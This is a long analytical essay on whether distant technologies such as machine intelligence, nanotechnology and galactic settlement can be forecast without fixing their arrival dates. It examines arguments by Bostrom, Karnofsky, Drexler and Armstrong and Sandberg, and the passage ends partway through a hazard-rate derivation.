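# Whether far-future technology can be predicted without settling when it will arrive

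## The claim that only the dates are in dispute

Long-range technology forecasters try to predict whether people will ever develop a given technology, and when. They call an estimate of the date a timeline. A timeline is usually a probability distribution over years, and timelines for the same technology can differ by decades or centuries. Some writers hold that most people who disagree about when machines will match human intelligence, or when humanity will settle other star systems, agree that it will happen eventually. If so, a writer can bracket timelines, which means arguing about a future technology while deliberately leaving its arrival date open. Such an argument rests on an undated prediction, which is a claim that something will happen, with no deadline.

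In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists technologies that would give people important new powers, including control over the biochemistry of ageing, drugs that reshape mood and personality, nanotechnology and machine intelligence. He challenges anyone who thinks these will not come to consider whether they doubt the technologies' ultimate feasibility or only the timescale. He accepts that some will be difficult to develop, but asks whether that is a reason to think nobody will ever develop them: "Not even in 50 years? 200 years? 10,000 years?"

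The question works by increasing the number of years allowed. Most objections to a distant technology (it costs too much, nobody knows where to start, progress has been slow) are reasons to doubt that it will come soon, and they weaken as the period gets longer. A sceptic who still answers "never" at 10,000 years needs a different kind of reason, which Bostrom describes. The difficulty would have to be one that can't be broken down into manageable steps, because people who can manage each step will eventually complete even a long list of them. For example, every route might require an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors, so that engineers could neither reach it by trial and error nor assemble it from parts they had tested separately.

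The challenge reflects a more general view that distance in time need not make things harder to predict. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller. It may be quite predictable that she will be at her destination after five hours, even if nobody can say where she will be after one. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar point about an ice cube dropped into a glass of hot water. Nobody can calculate where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later, but the cube will melt. Quirk quotes this example with approval in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. Yudkowsky and Soares call such forecasts "easy calls", and they include the forecast that if something looks possible under the laws of physics, someone will eventually do it.

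These images support an undated prediction less than they first appear to. We can predict that the ice cube will melt because almost every path the molecules could take leads to a glass without a cube in it. We can predict that the traveller will arrive because the road exists, she wants to get to the end of it, and we know roughly how long the drive takes. If any of these conditions is missing, the forecast that depends on it is no longer justified. Both examples also have a deadline, of ten minutes or five hours. They do show that a later state can be easier to foresee than an earlier one, but they leave open whether a forecaster with no idea how long the road is can still be confident that the traveller will arrive.

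There is a good case for separating the question of whether a technology will arrive from the question of when. The physicist Leo Szilard was the first to see that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and in 1939 he wrote to warn the United States about atomic weapons. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that he could not have added that the first one would be ready to test in six years. Predicted dates for the "singularity", a hypothetical burst of technological change abrupt enough to transform the human condition, have a poor record. Bostrom noted that I. J. Good, writing in 1965, expected it before 2000, that Vernor Vinge in 1993 expected it before 2023, and that Ray Kurzweil in 2005 expected it by 2045, so the date had receded by roughly one year per year. This is a reason to distrust the dates,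 but not obviously a reason to trust the prediction without them, since a receding date fits both an event that is merely late and one that will never come.

### Karnofsky's galactic chart

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, does something similar with a chart in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*. He begins with a view that he expects readers to find incredible. He thinks there is a good chance that productivity will explode by 2100, which could quickly lead to a civilisation able to send spacecraft throughout the galaxy, mine other planets and build lasting settlements. He marks this on the chart, which covers the galaxy's history from the long ages without life to the completion of settlement. The last stretch takes about 1.4 billion years. He gets this figure by dividing the distance to the edge of the Milky Way by the speed of a fast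 existing spacecraft, and he suspects that it is far too long.

Karnofsky then imagines a "conservative" opponent who agrees about where humanity could end up but thinks it will take much longer. This opponent argues that AI systems have deeper limits than Karnofsky allows, and that overcoming them will take an enormous number of scientific breakthroughs and about 500 years, which is more time than has passed since Newton. Karnofsky next supposes an even more conservative view, in which progress stagnates, today's civilisations collapse, many more rise and fall, and the ability to expand through the galaxy comes only after 100,000 years, ten times the age of human civilisation. The gap between this view and his own is less than a pixel on the chart, and he concludes that in the scheme of things the two are the same.

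That is correct as a statement about the chart. If the chart covers 15 billion years and is 1,500 pixels wide, each pixel stands for ten million years, and 100,000 years is a hundredth of a pixel. A disagreement of five million years would also be invisible. Karnofsky defends the linear scale by saying that his subject is how small a slice of all time the decisive period occupies, and the scale is fair for that purpose. But the chart can't help anyone whose question is about decades, because differences of that size don't show on it.

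Karnofsky has met this complaint in another form. He reports that readers of an essay arguing that present rates of economic growth cannot last another 10,000 years tended to reply that he should call them in a few thousand years. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, he answers that far more people will live over the coming billions of years than over the next few generations, and that actions today, such as lowering the risk of an existential catastrophe, could matter to all of them. He also finds that imagining an observer billions of years old makes it easier to notice how odd the last two centuries have been. These are reasons to take an interest in the very long run, but they are not evidence that any particular technology will arrive in it.

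Karnofsky makes two concessions. He grants that the conservative view is less urgent for the present generation, though he adds that it still places people now alive in a tiny and very significant slice of history. His larger concession is that humanity, or its descendants, might never spread through the galaxy. It might be effectively impossible, nobody might want to do it, settlements might not endure, humanity might destroy itself, another species might get there first or be hiding there already, or the world might be a simulation. He puts the combined probability of these at more than 50%, so he thinks the event at the end of his chart probably won't happen. But he argues that overwhelming confidence in "never" would require "wild" certainty about the limits of technology, the choices people will make, or the inevitability of extinction. He asks readers to accept at most that the expansion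 is "at least reasonably likely".

### From "possible" to "by 2100"

A phrase like "everyone agrees it is coming" can stand for any of four claims about a technology X:

- X is physically possible, meaning consistent with the laws of nature and with the available matter and energy, whether or not anyone can build it.
- People will develop X if research continues.
- People will develop X.
- People will develop X by a given date.

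Each is harder to establish than the one above it, and a person can accept any of them and reject the next. Suppose X is the ability to found lasting settlements around other stars. This is a capability, meaning something a technology lets people do, whatever device achieves it, so a forecast of X does not depend on any one design of starship.

Someone may accept that interstellar settlement is physically possible, since existing spacecraft move fast enough to cross the galaxy in a billion years or so, but doubt that research would ever achieve it. Perhaps machines that can rebuild an industrial economy on a bare planet are so hard to make that another 100,000 years of effort would not produce them. This person thinks settlement is possible but not feasible, where "feasible" means physically possible and reachable by a sequence of steps that people could carry out.

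A second person thinks continued research would lead to interstellar settlement but expects the research to stop. Humanity may destroy itself first, or it may decide against the work, although Bostrom observes that such a decision would have to bind every country and hold for tens of thousands of years. The difference between "will happen" and "will happen if research continues" also matters a great deal in practice. Yudkowsky and Soares regard it as an easy call that artificial minds will exceed human ones, and, as Quirk reports, they want an international agreement to stop AI from advancing. Such an agreement makes sense only if the outcome depends on whether the research continues.

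Karnofsky's conservative opponent accepts that people will one day be able to settle the galaxy and disputes only the date. Of the three disagreements, this is the only one that is just about timing.

Having a capability also differs from using it, and Bostrom says explicitly that the first does not imply the second. Karnofsky's conservative grants that humanity will get the *ability* to expand. Karnofsky's figure of more than 50% is for the possibility that humanity never does expand, partly because expansion might be feasible but nobody might want it. A reader who confuses the ability to expand with actual expansion will think that Karnofsky has conceded more about technology than he has.

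Each uncertain step also lowers the chance that X ever arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives 95% to X being physically possible, 80% to research delivering it if it is possible and research continues, and 60% to research continuing long enough. If X cannot arrive any other way, the chance that it ever arrives is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 46%. This person thinks X will more likely than not never arrive, even though each step is likely to succeed. Bostrom asks whether the doubt is about feasibility or timescale, which leaves out doubt about whether research will continue long enough. He does discuss extinction, collapse and a deliberate halt at length elsewhere in the same essay, so his view as a whole accounts for that doubt.

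### The argument in premises

With the claims apart, the case for bracketing timelines looks like this:

1. X is physically possible.
2. X is feasible: some sequence of steps that people could carry out leads to it.
3. If X is feasible and research continues, people will eventually develop X.
4. Research will continue for long enough.
5. People who disagree about the timeline of X nevertheless accept premises 1 to 4.
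6. The conclusion that the writer wants to draw depends on whether X arrives and not on when.

Therefore the writer can treat the arrival of X as common ground and leave the date open.

Premises 1 to 3 establish only that X will come if research continues, and premise 4 is needed to remove that condition. Exploratory engineering, which uses established science to show what people could build with tools that do not yet exist, bears on premises 1 and 2. Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture is that if research does not effectively cease, it will eventually supply every important basic capability that technology could provide. If true, the conjecture would cover both premises 2 and 3. Premise 5 is about people rather than X. If it is false, the arrival of X may still be certain, but the writer has to argue for it.

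An argument can also get by with less than the full list. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, brackets timelines openly: the argument, he says, requires no assumptions about the timescale and works equally well if advanced technology is hundreds of thousands of years away. The algebra bears him out. Let *p* be the fraction of civilisations at the human level that ever reach technological maturity, *q* the fraction of those that take an interest in simulating their ancestors, and *n* the average number of such simulations that an interested civilisation runs. The fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live inside simulations is then

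*pqn* / (*pqn* + 1).

If *p* and *q* are each 1% and *n* is a million, *pqn* is 100 and the fraction is 100/101, or about 99%. Since a mature civilisation's computers could make *n* enormous, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things holds: *p* is close to zero, *q* is close to zero, or almost everyone with such experiences is simulated. His argument includes no dates, and it doesn't depend on premise 4, because one of the three possibilities is that almost no civilisation gets that far.

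The date can still matter here, because *p* is the chance of surviving until maturity, and a longer wait leaves more time for disaster. The same goes for Karnofsky's conservative, who postpones the galactic future by 100,000 years of rising and falling civilisations and then says that "sure", it will come. Bostrom remarks that the cumulative probability of extinction only goes up with time. Someone with a much longer timeline therefore has a reason to be less confident of premise 4, and we should perhaps expect people who disagree about when the technology will arrive to disagree somewhat about whether it will.

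### Sceptics with other quarrels

Some writers think that important disputes about future technology are really about dates. Calum Chace, who writes about AI, argues in *Forecasts should specify the timeframe* that apparently fundamental differences over the singularity come down to timing. Fisher and Severini (2025) reached a different view in *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the debate over whether AI will transform society. They found three separate disagreements: whether non-biological intelligence is possible at all, over what time frame anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether progress will accelerate, hold steady or stagnate.

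Some of the sceptics they describe reject premise 1. On their reading, the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn hold that intelligence arises only from biological evolution, and that something in the biology probably makes an artificial version impossible. If Bostrom asked them whether they mean "never" or "not for 10,000 years", they could answer "never". Neither answer fits Margaret Boden or Daron Acemoglu, who could reasonably decline to choose. Boden, a philosopher of AI, describes herself as sceptical of this type of long-range thinking in general, and Acemoglu, an economist, deliberately limited his analysis of AI's effects to the next ten years at most.

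Sometimes the parties disagree about whether their dispute is over a date. Kurzweil extrapolates exponential growth in technology. Theodore Modis, who has spent much of his career fitting S-shaped curves to data, replies that growth under competition runs into natural limits and that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil answers that he and Modis differ only over how long the curves will take to level off. But the height at which a curve levels off also matters, because if it flattens below the capability in question, that capability will never arrive. Ceilings are no easier to forecast than dates. In 2005 Modis fitted a curve on which internet use would level off at about 72%, and in the United States it has since passed 90%.

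Forecasters can also agree more about the near future than about the distant one. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, forecasters who expect AI to transform the world within a decade joined two critics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect gradual change like that brought by electricity. They agreed that an AI able to do virtually everything people can do, if it arrived within ten years, would not be a normal technology. Their predictions for the next few years also overlapped a good deal, but they "wildly" disagreed about the long-term future. In terms of Bostrom's traveller, they roughly agree on where she will be in an hour but not on where she is going. Narayanan and Kapoor think that where gradual change eventually leads is further ahead than anyone can reasonably foresee and plan for.

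### What "non-controversial" could mean

Premise 5 amounts to the claim that the arrival of X is non-controversial, which could mean at least three things: that experts agree, that science has established the point regardless of anyone's opinion, or merely that few people bother to deny it.

Calculations from known physics may exist without expert agreement. Molecular nanotechnology, the building of products by machinery that places individual molecules, was on Bostrom's list of foreseeable advances. A considerable body of theoretical work supported it, but he acknowledged in a note that this work had not produced a consensus that the technology was feasible. Expert agreement is itself only weak evidence that a view is right when the experts do not share a method. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares disputes about human-level AI to what the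 historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which practitioners have no common standard for what counts as evidence.

The weakest sense is also the easiest to slip into, and careful writers say when they are relying on it. Bostrom's simulation argument assumes that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious. He says that the general thesis behind this assumption is "not entirely uncontroversial" but takes it as given, adding that he needs only a weaker version that is quite widely accepted. Karnofsky puts eventual galactic settlement no higher than reasonably likely. He says that many readers will find the claim intuitive, that some will not, and that he does not plan to defend it in depth for now. That is a fair way to begin an essay, but it leaves premise 5 without evidence. The absence of objections is also poor evidence when some of the likeliest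 objectors have declined to discuss the period. Acemoglu stopped at ten years, so his silence about the next ten thousand does not support any claim about them.

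## Showing from known science what could be built

If few people have studied a distant technology, their agreement that it will come is weak evidence, and a calculation may be stronger. When established physics shows that a device would work, premise 1 (that the technology is physically possible) no longer depends on how many people believe it. K. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who popularised molecular nanotechnology, turned this approach into a method in the third chapter of *Engines of Creation* (1986) and later called it exploratory engineering.

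Drexler distinguishes projecting possibilities from predicting events. Predicting a first Moon landing requires guessing who will pay for it, which team will succeed and what will go wrong on the way, while projecting the possibility requires knowing only what a rocket could do if somebody built it. He compares technological competition to a race in which the runners' pace is unpredictable but the finish line is predictable, because the laws of nature fix it. In his later book *Radical Abundance* (2013), quoted in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, he describes the subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law". The race comparison depends on the track being open all the way and the runners continuing to run, which are premises 2 to 4.

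### The method step by step

An exploratory engineer starts with a kind of device that present tools cannot make. The engineer assumes better tools, such as a factory that can put molecules wherever a designer wants them, but not new physics. One of Drexler's rules, reproduced in Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes*, is to ask only questions that current science can answer. In *Theoretical Applied Science*, Szabo (1994) gives wormhole designs as an example of what this excludes, because the physics behind them is too new. Another is the prediction that meteorologists will one day forecast the weather far ahead, because that would take a scientific discovery and not just better engineering.

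Engineers can also use safety margins to allow for what they don't know. Suppose a strut has to carry a load of 100 units, and the engineer's model of the material may be wrong by 10% for reasons nobody understands. A scientist would want to find the reasons, but an engineer can specify a strut that the model rates at 150 units, which will hold at least 135 even if it is 10% weaker than predicted. Drexler's advice in such a case is to "Add a 50 percent margin of safety, and move on." The engineer only needs to show that the load stays below the limit, which is much easier than calculating the exact limit.

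A design that passes these tests gives a lower bound on what people could build. Drexler explains that one sound design is enough to establish feasibility, because a feasibility claim is about the existence of at least one system that does the job, whereas a physical theory is about all systems and can be refuted by one counterexample. Later inventors may raise the bound by finding a better design, but it won't fall if they don't find one. Szabo adds that new discoveries would not undo the result, because it rests on thoroughly tested theories.

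Setting an upper bound on the information a computer of a given size can hold requires a law that covers every arrangement of matter, because the best computer anyone has thought of may not be the best possible. The Bekenstein bound is one such law, which limits the information in a given volume with a given energy.

All this assumes that the design is sound, but a design that exists only on paper is untested. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) grant that some part of any preliminary design will almost certainly prove unworkable, and they address the objection that this makes the exercise worthless. The objection is more serious if the parts have no substitutes. A hypothetical design that needs all 20 of its parts, each with an independent 95% chance of working, has only a 36% chance of working as a whole. If every part has a backup with the same independent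 chance, the figure for the whole design rises to 95%.

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky made much the same point without numbers in his foreword to Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. He wrote that reasoning about the far future is like building a very tall, slender tower, so each important step needs several supports before the next one begins. The supports have to be independent, because a backup adds very little if it relies on the same untested estimate of friction as the part it backs up.

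### Leonardo's bearings and his flying machines

Drexler uses Leonardo da Vinci to show how far such reasoning can be trusted. Leonardo drew ball bearings and flying machines, both ahead of their time, and how strange they seemed was no guide to which would work. The bearings were sound because he knew the mechanics of solid parts that roll against one another. The flying machines failed because there was no science of aerodynamics yet, so he could not work out a wing's lift or the power needed for flight.

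Leonardo's drawings are easier to sort now than they were in his time because we have the aerodynamics he lacked. He may not have known that anything was missing, and a modern designer could likewise miss a gap in a calculation. His flying machines failed as designs, but human flight was possible all along, so a bad design is poor evidence that a goal is out of reach. Someone in 1500 who said that people would one day fly was right, but could not have established it by Drexler's method.

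### Reaching orbit on paper

Drexler's usual precedent is spaceflight, where the calculation is short enough to do in full. A rocket gains speed by throwing mass backwards. If a rocket of mass *m* ejects a small amount *dm* at an exhaust speed *v*ₑ, its own speed rises by *v*ₑ *dm*/*m*. Adding up these gains as the mass falls from *m*₀ at ignition to *m*₁ at burnout gives the rocket equation:

Δ*v* = *v*ₑ ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

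Here Δ*v* is the total gain in speed. Reaching low orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including what the rocket loses to gravity and air resistance. Hydrogen burned with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s, so the mass ratio *m*₀/*m*₁ has to be e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5. At an exhaust speed of 3.0 km/s, closer to what kerosene gives, the ratio is about 23.

A ratio of 23 means everything except the propellant must fit into 4.4% of the launch weight. If tanks, engines and structure make up 10% of a fuelled rocket, the ratio can't exceed 10 even with no payload, and the rocket can reach only 6.9 km/s. Staging solves the problem by dropping empty tanks on the way up. If two stages share the 9.4 km/s equally and each has 10% dead weight, each needs a ratio of only 4.8, and the payload comes to about 1.5% of the launch weight.

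With three stages, the payload is about 2.2% of the launch weight, and it is still 0.7% if the dead weight doubles to 20% of each stage. The conclusion that a staged chemical rocket can reach orbit therefore holds even if the estimated weight of the hardware is far off. A single stage burning hydrogen has no such margin, because its payload falls from 2% to nothing if the dead weight rises from 10% to 12%.

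Engineers in the early twentieth century could do this calculation. In a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler*, Drexler writes that they lacked the expertise and metalworking to build large aerospace vehicles, but understood the physics and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures with reasonable accuracy. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published his analysis of space travel by rocket in 1903, and the first satellite was launched in 1957. The equation would have been just as true if the launch had happened in 1930 or 2100. It can be used to calculate how much propellant each tonne of payload needs, but not to predict the other costs or that the builders would be governments that wanted long-range missiles.

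Engineers can make similar calculations for materials that nobody can yet make in bulk. *Computational Molecular Nanotechnology at NASA Ames Research Center, 1996* (1996) describes an analysis in which McKendree replaced the titanium in existing designs for single-stage rockets with diamondoid, a diamond-like material that molecular manufacturing might supply. The payload rose from 1–5% of the launch weight to 9–12%. This too is a lower bound, because McKendree changed only the structural material, and an engineer who redesigned the vehicle around diamondoid could presumably do better. The estimate applies only if somebody finds a way to make diamondoid.

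Sometimes the tools needed to build a design are developed later. Drexler worked on solar sails, which sunlight pushes through space, when nobody could build them. *Exploratory Engineering and Solar Sailing* (McCray, 2015) recounts that by 2015 the Planetary Society was about to launch one.

### From a design to a way of making it

A sound design establishes premise 1, but premise 2 also requires a sequence of steps from present tools to the finished device. The US National Research Council faced this difficulty when it reviewed molecular manufacturing, while scientists were still arguing over whether Drexler's assemblers could work at all. *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), the council's report, compared his analysis with Tsiolkovsky's of 1903 and with studies of space elevators made from hypothetical carbon-nanotube composites. Tsiolkovsky's analysis led to a working technology in just over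 fifty years, but the space elevator studies have not led to one yet. The committee wrote that modelling the stability of a structure "does not tell one how to build it", and that the arguments for molecular manufacturing did not yet amount to a research plan.

In his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler tries to supply the missing steps by working backwards from advanced factories to smaller, softer and simpler systems that might make them. He described the same approach in a talk covered by the Oxford Martin School's *Don’t count on nanotechnology to find the ‘fix’ for C02 emissions* (2014). The engineer asks what people could build with tools slightly better than today's, then what they could build with the results, and so finds a series of intermediate steps.

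Each intermediate technology has to be worth paying for as well as physically possible. Szabo credits Tim May with pointing out that a "product desert", a long stretch of development with nothing to sell, may lie between present industry and nanotechnology. To find out whether it can be crossed, Szabo recommends adding business plans to the engineering, with projected costs and cash flows for products that may be decades away. These plans depend on assumptions about markets, which are much less certain than physical properties such as the strength of aluminium.

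### Birds, cells and brains

Sometimes a working example in nature shows that something is possible, and no calculation is needed. Birds show that a body heavier than air can fly, cells show that machinery made of single molecules can work, and brains show that a kilogram or so of matter can think. Such an existence proof is stronger evidence than a design on paper, because evolution has already overcome any hidden difficulties at least once. Richard Jones, a physicist who has argued with Drexler about nanotechnology, accepts the proof from cells. In Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he answers "Yes" to the question of whether people will be able to make working machines on the scale of single molecules, and gives the same reason as Drexler, that cells are full of them.

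An existence proof shows that a capability is possible, but not that a particular artificial route to it will work. Birds showed that flight was possible, but people who tried to copy their flapping wings failed for centuries, and the aeroplane that finally worked had fixed wings and an engine. In a debate on nanotechnology at the University of Nottingham (transcript in Moriarty, 2005), one speaker called the machinery of cells a "tremendous existence proof" of a radical kind of nanotechnology, then asked whether it proved that Drexler's kind was feasible. Cells mostly use soft proteins in water, whereas Drexler's advanced designs use stiff, diamond-like parts, so the success of cells leaves much about those designs unproved.

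The brain is an existence proof for human-level intelligence, and its computing power can be estimated. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier reached 10¹⁴ by scaling up from the retina. If the higher figure captures everything relevant that the brain does, human-level intelligence need not take more computing than that.

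Bostrom thought that building artificial intelligence by imitating the brain could prove unexpectedly hard if each mental function depended on its own hopelessly complicated inborn wiring, though he considered this unlikely. The existence of brains also doesn't answer Searle and McGinn's doubts about artificial intelligence, since every brain we know of is a product of biological evolution.

### Six hours of sunlight

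In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) used exploratory engineering to study how hard it would be for a civilisation to send self-copying probes to every galaxy it could reach. If it were easy, the absence of visible aliens would be more puzzling. They admit that it is much easier to show that a machine is compatible with known physics than to show that people could plausibly build it. To get from the first to the second, they assume that people can eventually do under their own control anything that happens in nature, and that people can automate any task they can perform.

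The first assumption generalizes from existence proofs. Because cells copy themselves and brains think, Armstrong and Sandberg consider it plausible that self-replicating machines and AI will be available within the next few millennia. The second assumption means that size alone is not an obstacle, because machines can build more machines.

Their scheme begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. These power automated mines, which turn the planet into solar collectors and launch them into orbit around the Sun. The collectors beam back power for more mining, so their number grows exponentially, and after 31 years nothing is left of Mercury. The power then goes to electromagnetic launchers that fire probes at other galaxies. Each probe carries fuel to slow down on arrival and a 30-gram replicator that will then build more probes.

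In the version that uses the most energy, the probes weigh 15 tonnes, have fusion rockets and travel at 80% of the speed of light. Launching two to each of 762 million galaxies takes 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so if the collectors convert a third of that and the launchers are 50% efficient, the launches take six hours (21,600 seconds).

This sum combines measured quantities with assumptions of very different strength:

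| Part of the scheme | Established | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Bacteria copy themselves, and an acorn of one gram grows into a tree that makes more acorns | A 30-gram machine with AI and manipulator arms can do the equivalent on an asteroid |
| Power | The Sun's output; Mercury's mass and approximate composition | Fully automated mining; half the planet is usable; five years to turn rock into collectors in orbit |
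| Launch | The energy needed to reach a given speed | Launchers that are 50% efficient at up to 99% of the speed of light |
| Crossing | Astronomers' limits on dust between galaxies | A probe folds to a cross-section of 1 cm², survives impacts as strong as a grenade blast and repairs itself |
| Slowing down | The relativistic rocket equation; the energy that fission and fusion release | Engines close to their theoretical efficiency; 95% of the rocket's mass is fuel |

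Armstrong and Sandberg say that most of the steps have alternatives, and they leave out some helpful ones, such as braking against a galaxy's magnetic field. They also repeat the calculation with a 500-tonne replicator, based on a cautious design from 1980. In the fusion case, the launches then take 11,400 years, nearly seventeen million times longer than in the first calculation. That is still very short compared with the age of a galaxy, so the main conclusion holds even if the replicator is much heavier than first assumed.

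They regard the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust as their weakest inputs. Their slowest probes brake from half the speed of light with fission engines, which they assume reach 90% of the theoretical efficiency. They note that current reactor designs could exceed 50%. At 50%, the rocket equation raises the launch weight of a probe from about 31 tonnes to roughly 3,500. The launches would then need about a hundred times as much energy, but would still take only about two days instead of half an hour.

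Dust could do more damage, because the number of probes needed per galaxy grows exponentially with the density of the dust. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 of the fastest probes, which travel at 99% of the speed of light, must set out for one to reach the most distant galaxies. If the dust were ten times denser, the same formula would give 31 to the tenth power, or several hundred trillion. They say it would then be problematic to reach beyond our local group of galaxies. Their formula gives no more than about a thousand slower probes per galaxy at that density, so a civilisation could still try, though fewer galaxies would be in reach.

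Armstrong and Sandberg's argument that expansion is physically possible is much fuller than Karnofsky's chart. Their argument that it is feasible rests mainly on the two general assumptions about copying nature and automation, and the arithmetic will not persuade a reader who doubts either. The 31 years in their calculation begin when somebody has a self-expanding factory on Mercury, and they do not say when that will be. For most of the paper they also assume that humanity has a burning desire to colonise the universe, and they discuss motives only afterwards.

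### The missing date

Drexler has expressed different views on timing. In a letter that opens the 2006 edition of his book, he wrote that abilities on the scale he described "may arrive sooner than most would expect". He based this on the rapid progress of DNA technology and microelectronics over the previous 50 years. In a talk in January 2014, he warned policymakers not to rely on nanotechnology to solve problems such as climate change because, as the Oxford Martin School reports, the time needed to get there "is unknown". That warning follows from his method, which shows what could be built but not when. The economist Robin Hanson complains on Overcoming Bias that Drexler gives no good argument for expecting the technology to arrive suddenly.

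Minsky thought it virtually impossible to predict in detail what would become technically feasible more than about half a century ahead. He argued that anyone who could foresee a technology that clearly could probably achieve it much sooner. This resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict future knowledge. A lower bound on what could be built avoids the problem because it relies only on existing knowledge, but for the same reason it can't show how long the remaining discoveries will take.

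Bostrom's estimates of the brain's computing power, in a 1998 paper, include no dates. To predict when computers would match them, he needed Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every year or two. He concluded that the best supercomputers would reach 10¹⁴ operations a second between 2004 and 2008 and 10¹⁷ between about 2015 and 2024. He trusted the trend for only about fifteen years. After that, he wrote, forecasters would have to look directly at what is physically feasible and accept more uncertainty about timing.

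Bostrom added that a feasibility study shows at best what will happen if people want it to, and that even where the demand exists, the study "will still not tell us when it will happen". The first part of that remark claims more than Szabo did, since he held only that such technologies *can* happen. People may want something that physics allows and never find a way to make it.

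## From "possible" to "will happen eventually"

Physics may allow a device, and engineers may even know how to build it, without anyone ever doing so. Bostrom tries to close this gap with the Technological Completion Conjecture in *The Future of Humanity*. The conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". By "possible" he means physically possible, so the conjecture goes straight from premise 1 to the arrival of X. If the conjecture is true, a forecaster can predict that somebody will find the intermediate steps without knowing what they are.

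Bostrom describes this as a bolder version of the idea that *most* of the important basic capabilities will come in the long run if development continues on a broad front. The milder idea is easier to believe but much less useful for forecasting a single technology, which may be one of the exceptions. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* overstates the conjecture by leaving out the words "important" and "basic", so that it covers every technological capability that physics allows. Taken literally, that can't be right, because physics allows a machine that engraves a different sonnet on every pebble of a given beach, and it's possible that nobody will ever want one.

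The conjecture rests on the idea that research priorities affect the order in which capabilities arrive, but not which ones people end up with. A neglected capability may come by an indirect route, or general advances in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that little effort is needed. Neural networks, the basis of most current AI, are a plausible example. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the key insights had to wait for cheap computing. He thinks somebody was likely to make the breakthrough once computing was cheap enough for any PhD student to experiment. Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, suggests in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that early attention and funding for a rival approach may have held neural networks back by decades. Both accounts fit the conjecture, which allows for delay.

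Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box, which represents the capabilities that technology could provide. Where you pour determines where the first piles form, but if you keep pouring, the sand eventually fills the box. The analogy assumes that the box is finite and has no sealed compartments, and the second assumption is most of what a sceptic would want him to prove.

He acknowledges that the conjecture could be false in two ways. Some capability might be too difficult to achieve even with indefinitely long effort. Or some capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research continues in other fields.

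### Three explanations for a permanent plateau

Bostrom doesn't prove the conjecture directly. He comes closest when he argues that technology is unlikely to level off permanently before it brings about a "posthuman condition". He uses this term for a level of technological or economic development that would radically change human life, for instance by multiplying life expectancy. He quickly dismisses a plateau at today's level, because it would mean that humanity had reached its final state during the fastest change in its history. A somewhat higher plateau is harder to rule out, and he considers three explanations for one.

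The simplest objection is that the technology may be physically impossible. Bostrom replies that the laws of physics appear to permit posthuman forms of organisation, and that he sees no fundamental obstacle to the technologies needed to build them.

The next explanation is difficulty. Bostrom again counts only difficulties that people can't divide into manageable steps, and he considers several. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that attempts to make complex systems safer often backfire, because each safeguard adds new ways for things to go wrong. Hiring more guards, for example, raises the chance that at least one of them is working for the attackers. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that software development had run into a complexity barrier. Bostrom also imagines a barrier in society as a whole, adapted from Joseph Tainter's theory that societies collapse when extra bureaucracy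 and infrastructure use more resources than they bring in. He answers that posthuman technologies may not need societies much more complex than today's. He finds problems with all the arguments about complex technologies, and adds that barriers would have to block every technology that could lead to a posthuman condition, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence.

That last reply makes a plateau less likely, but it gives little reason to expect any particular technology. Suppose there are three routes to a posthuman condition, and each has an independent 50% chance of being permanently blocked. The chance that all three are blocked is only 12.5%, so a plateau is unlikely. But the chance that all three are open is also 12.5%, and if each leads to an important capability that the others don't, the conjecture is true only if all three are open. Similarly, a writer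 who predicts nanotechnology without settling when it will arrive needs the route to nanotechnology to be open, and the prediction still fails if biotechnology transforms human life instead.

The remaining explanation is that humanity might decide to stop, or drift into institutions that block further development. Such a halt would have to bind every country for tens of thousands of years, stop underground research, and overcome what looks to Bostrom like an inexorable process of innovation. The cause of the halt also must not create a posthuman condition, as worldwide mind control or total surveillance might.

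This last difficulty also matters less for a single technology than for the plateau. If a world government used mind control to suppress X forever, Bostrom could say that humanity had become posthuman and that the plateau theory had failed, but X would still never arrive.

### The arithmetic of "eventually"

The claim that enough time makes arrival certain has a simple mathematical form. Let the hazard rate *h*ₜ be the chance that X arrives in year *t*, given that it has not arrived already. The chance that X is still missing after *T* years is (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*_T). Continuing the product over all future years gives

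P(ever) = 1 − ∏(1 − *h*ₜ).

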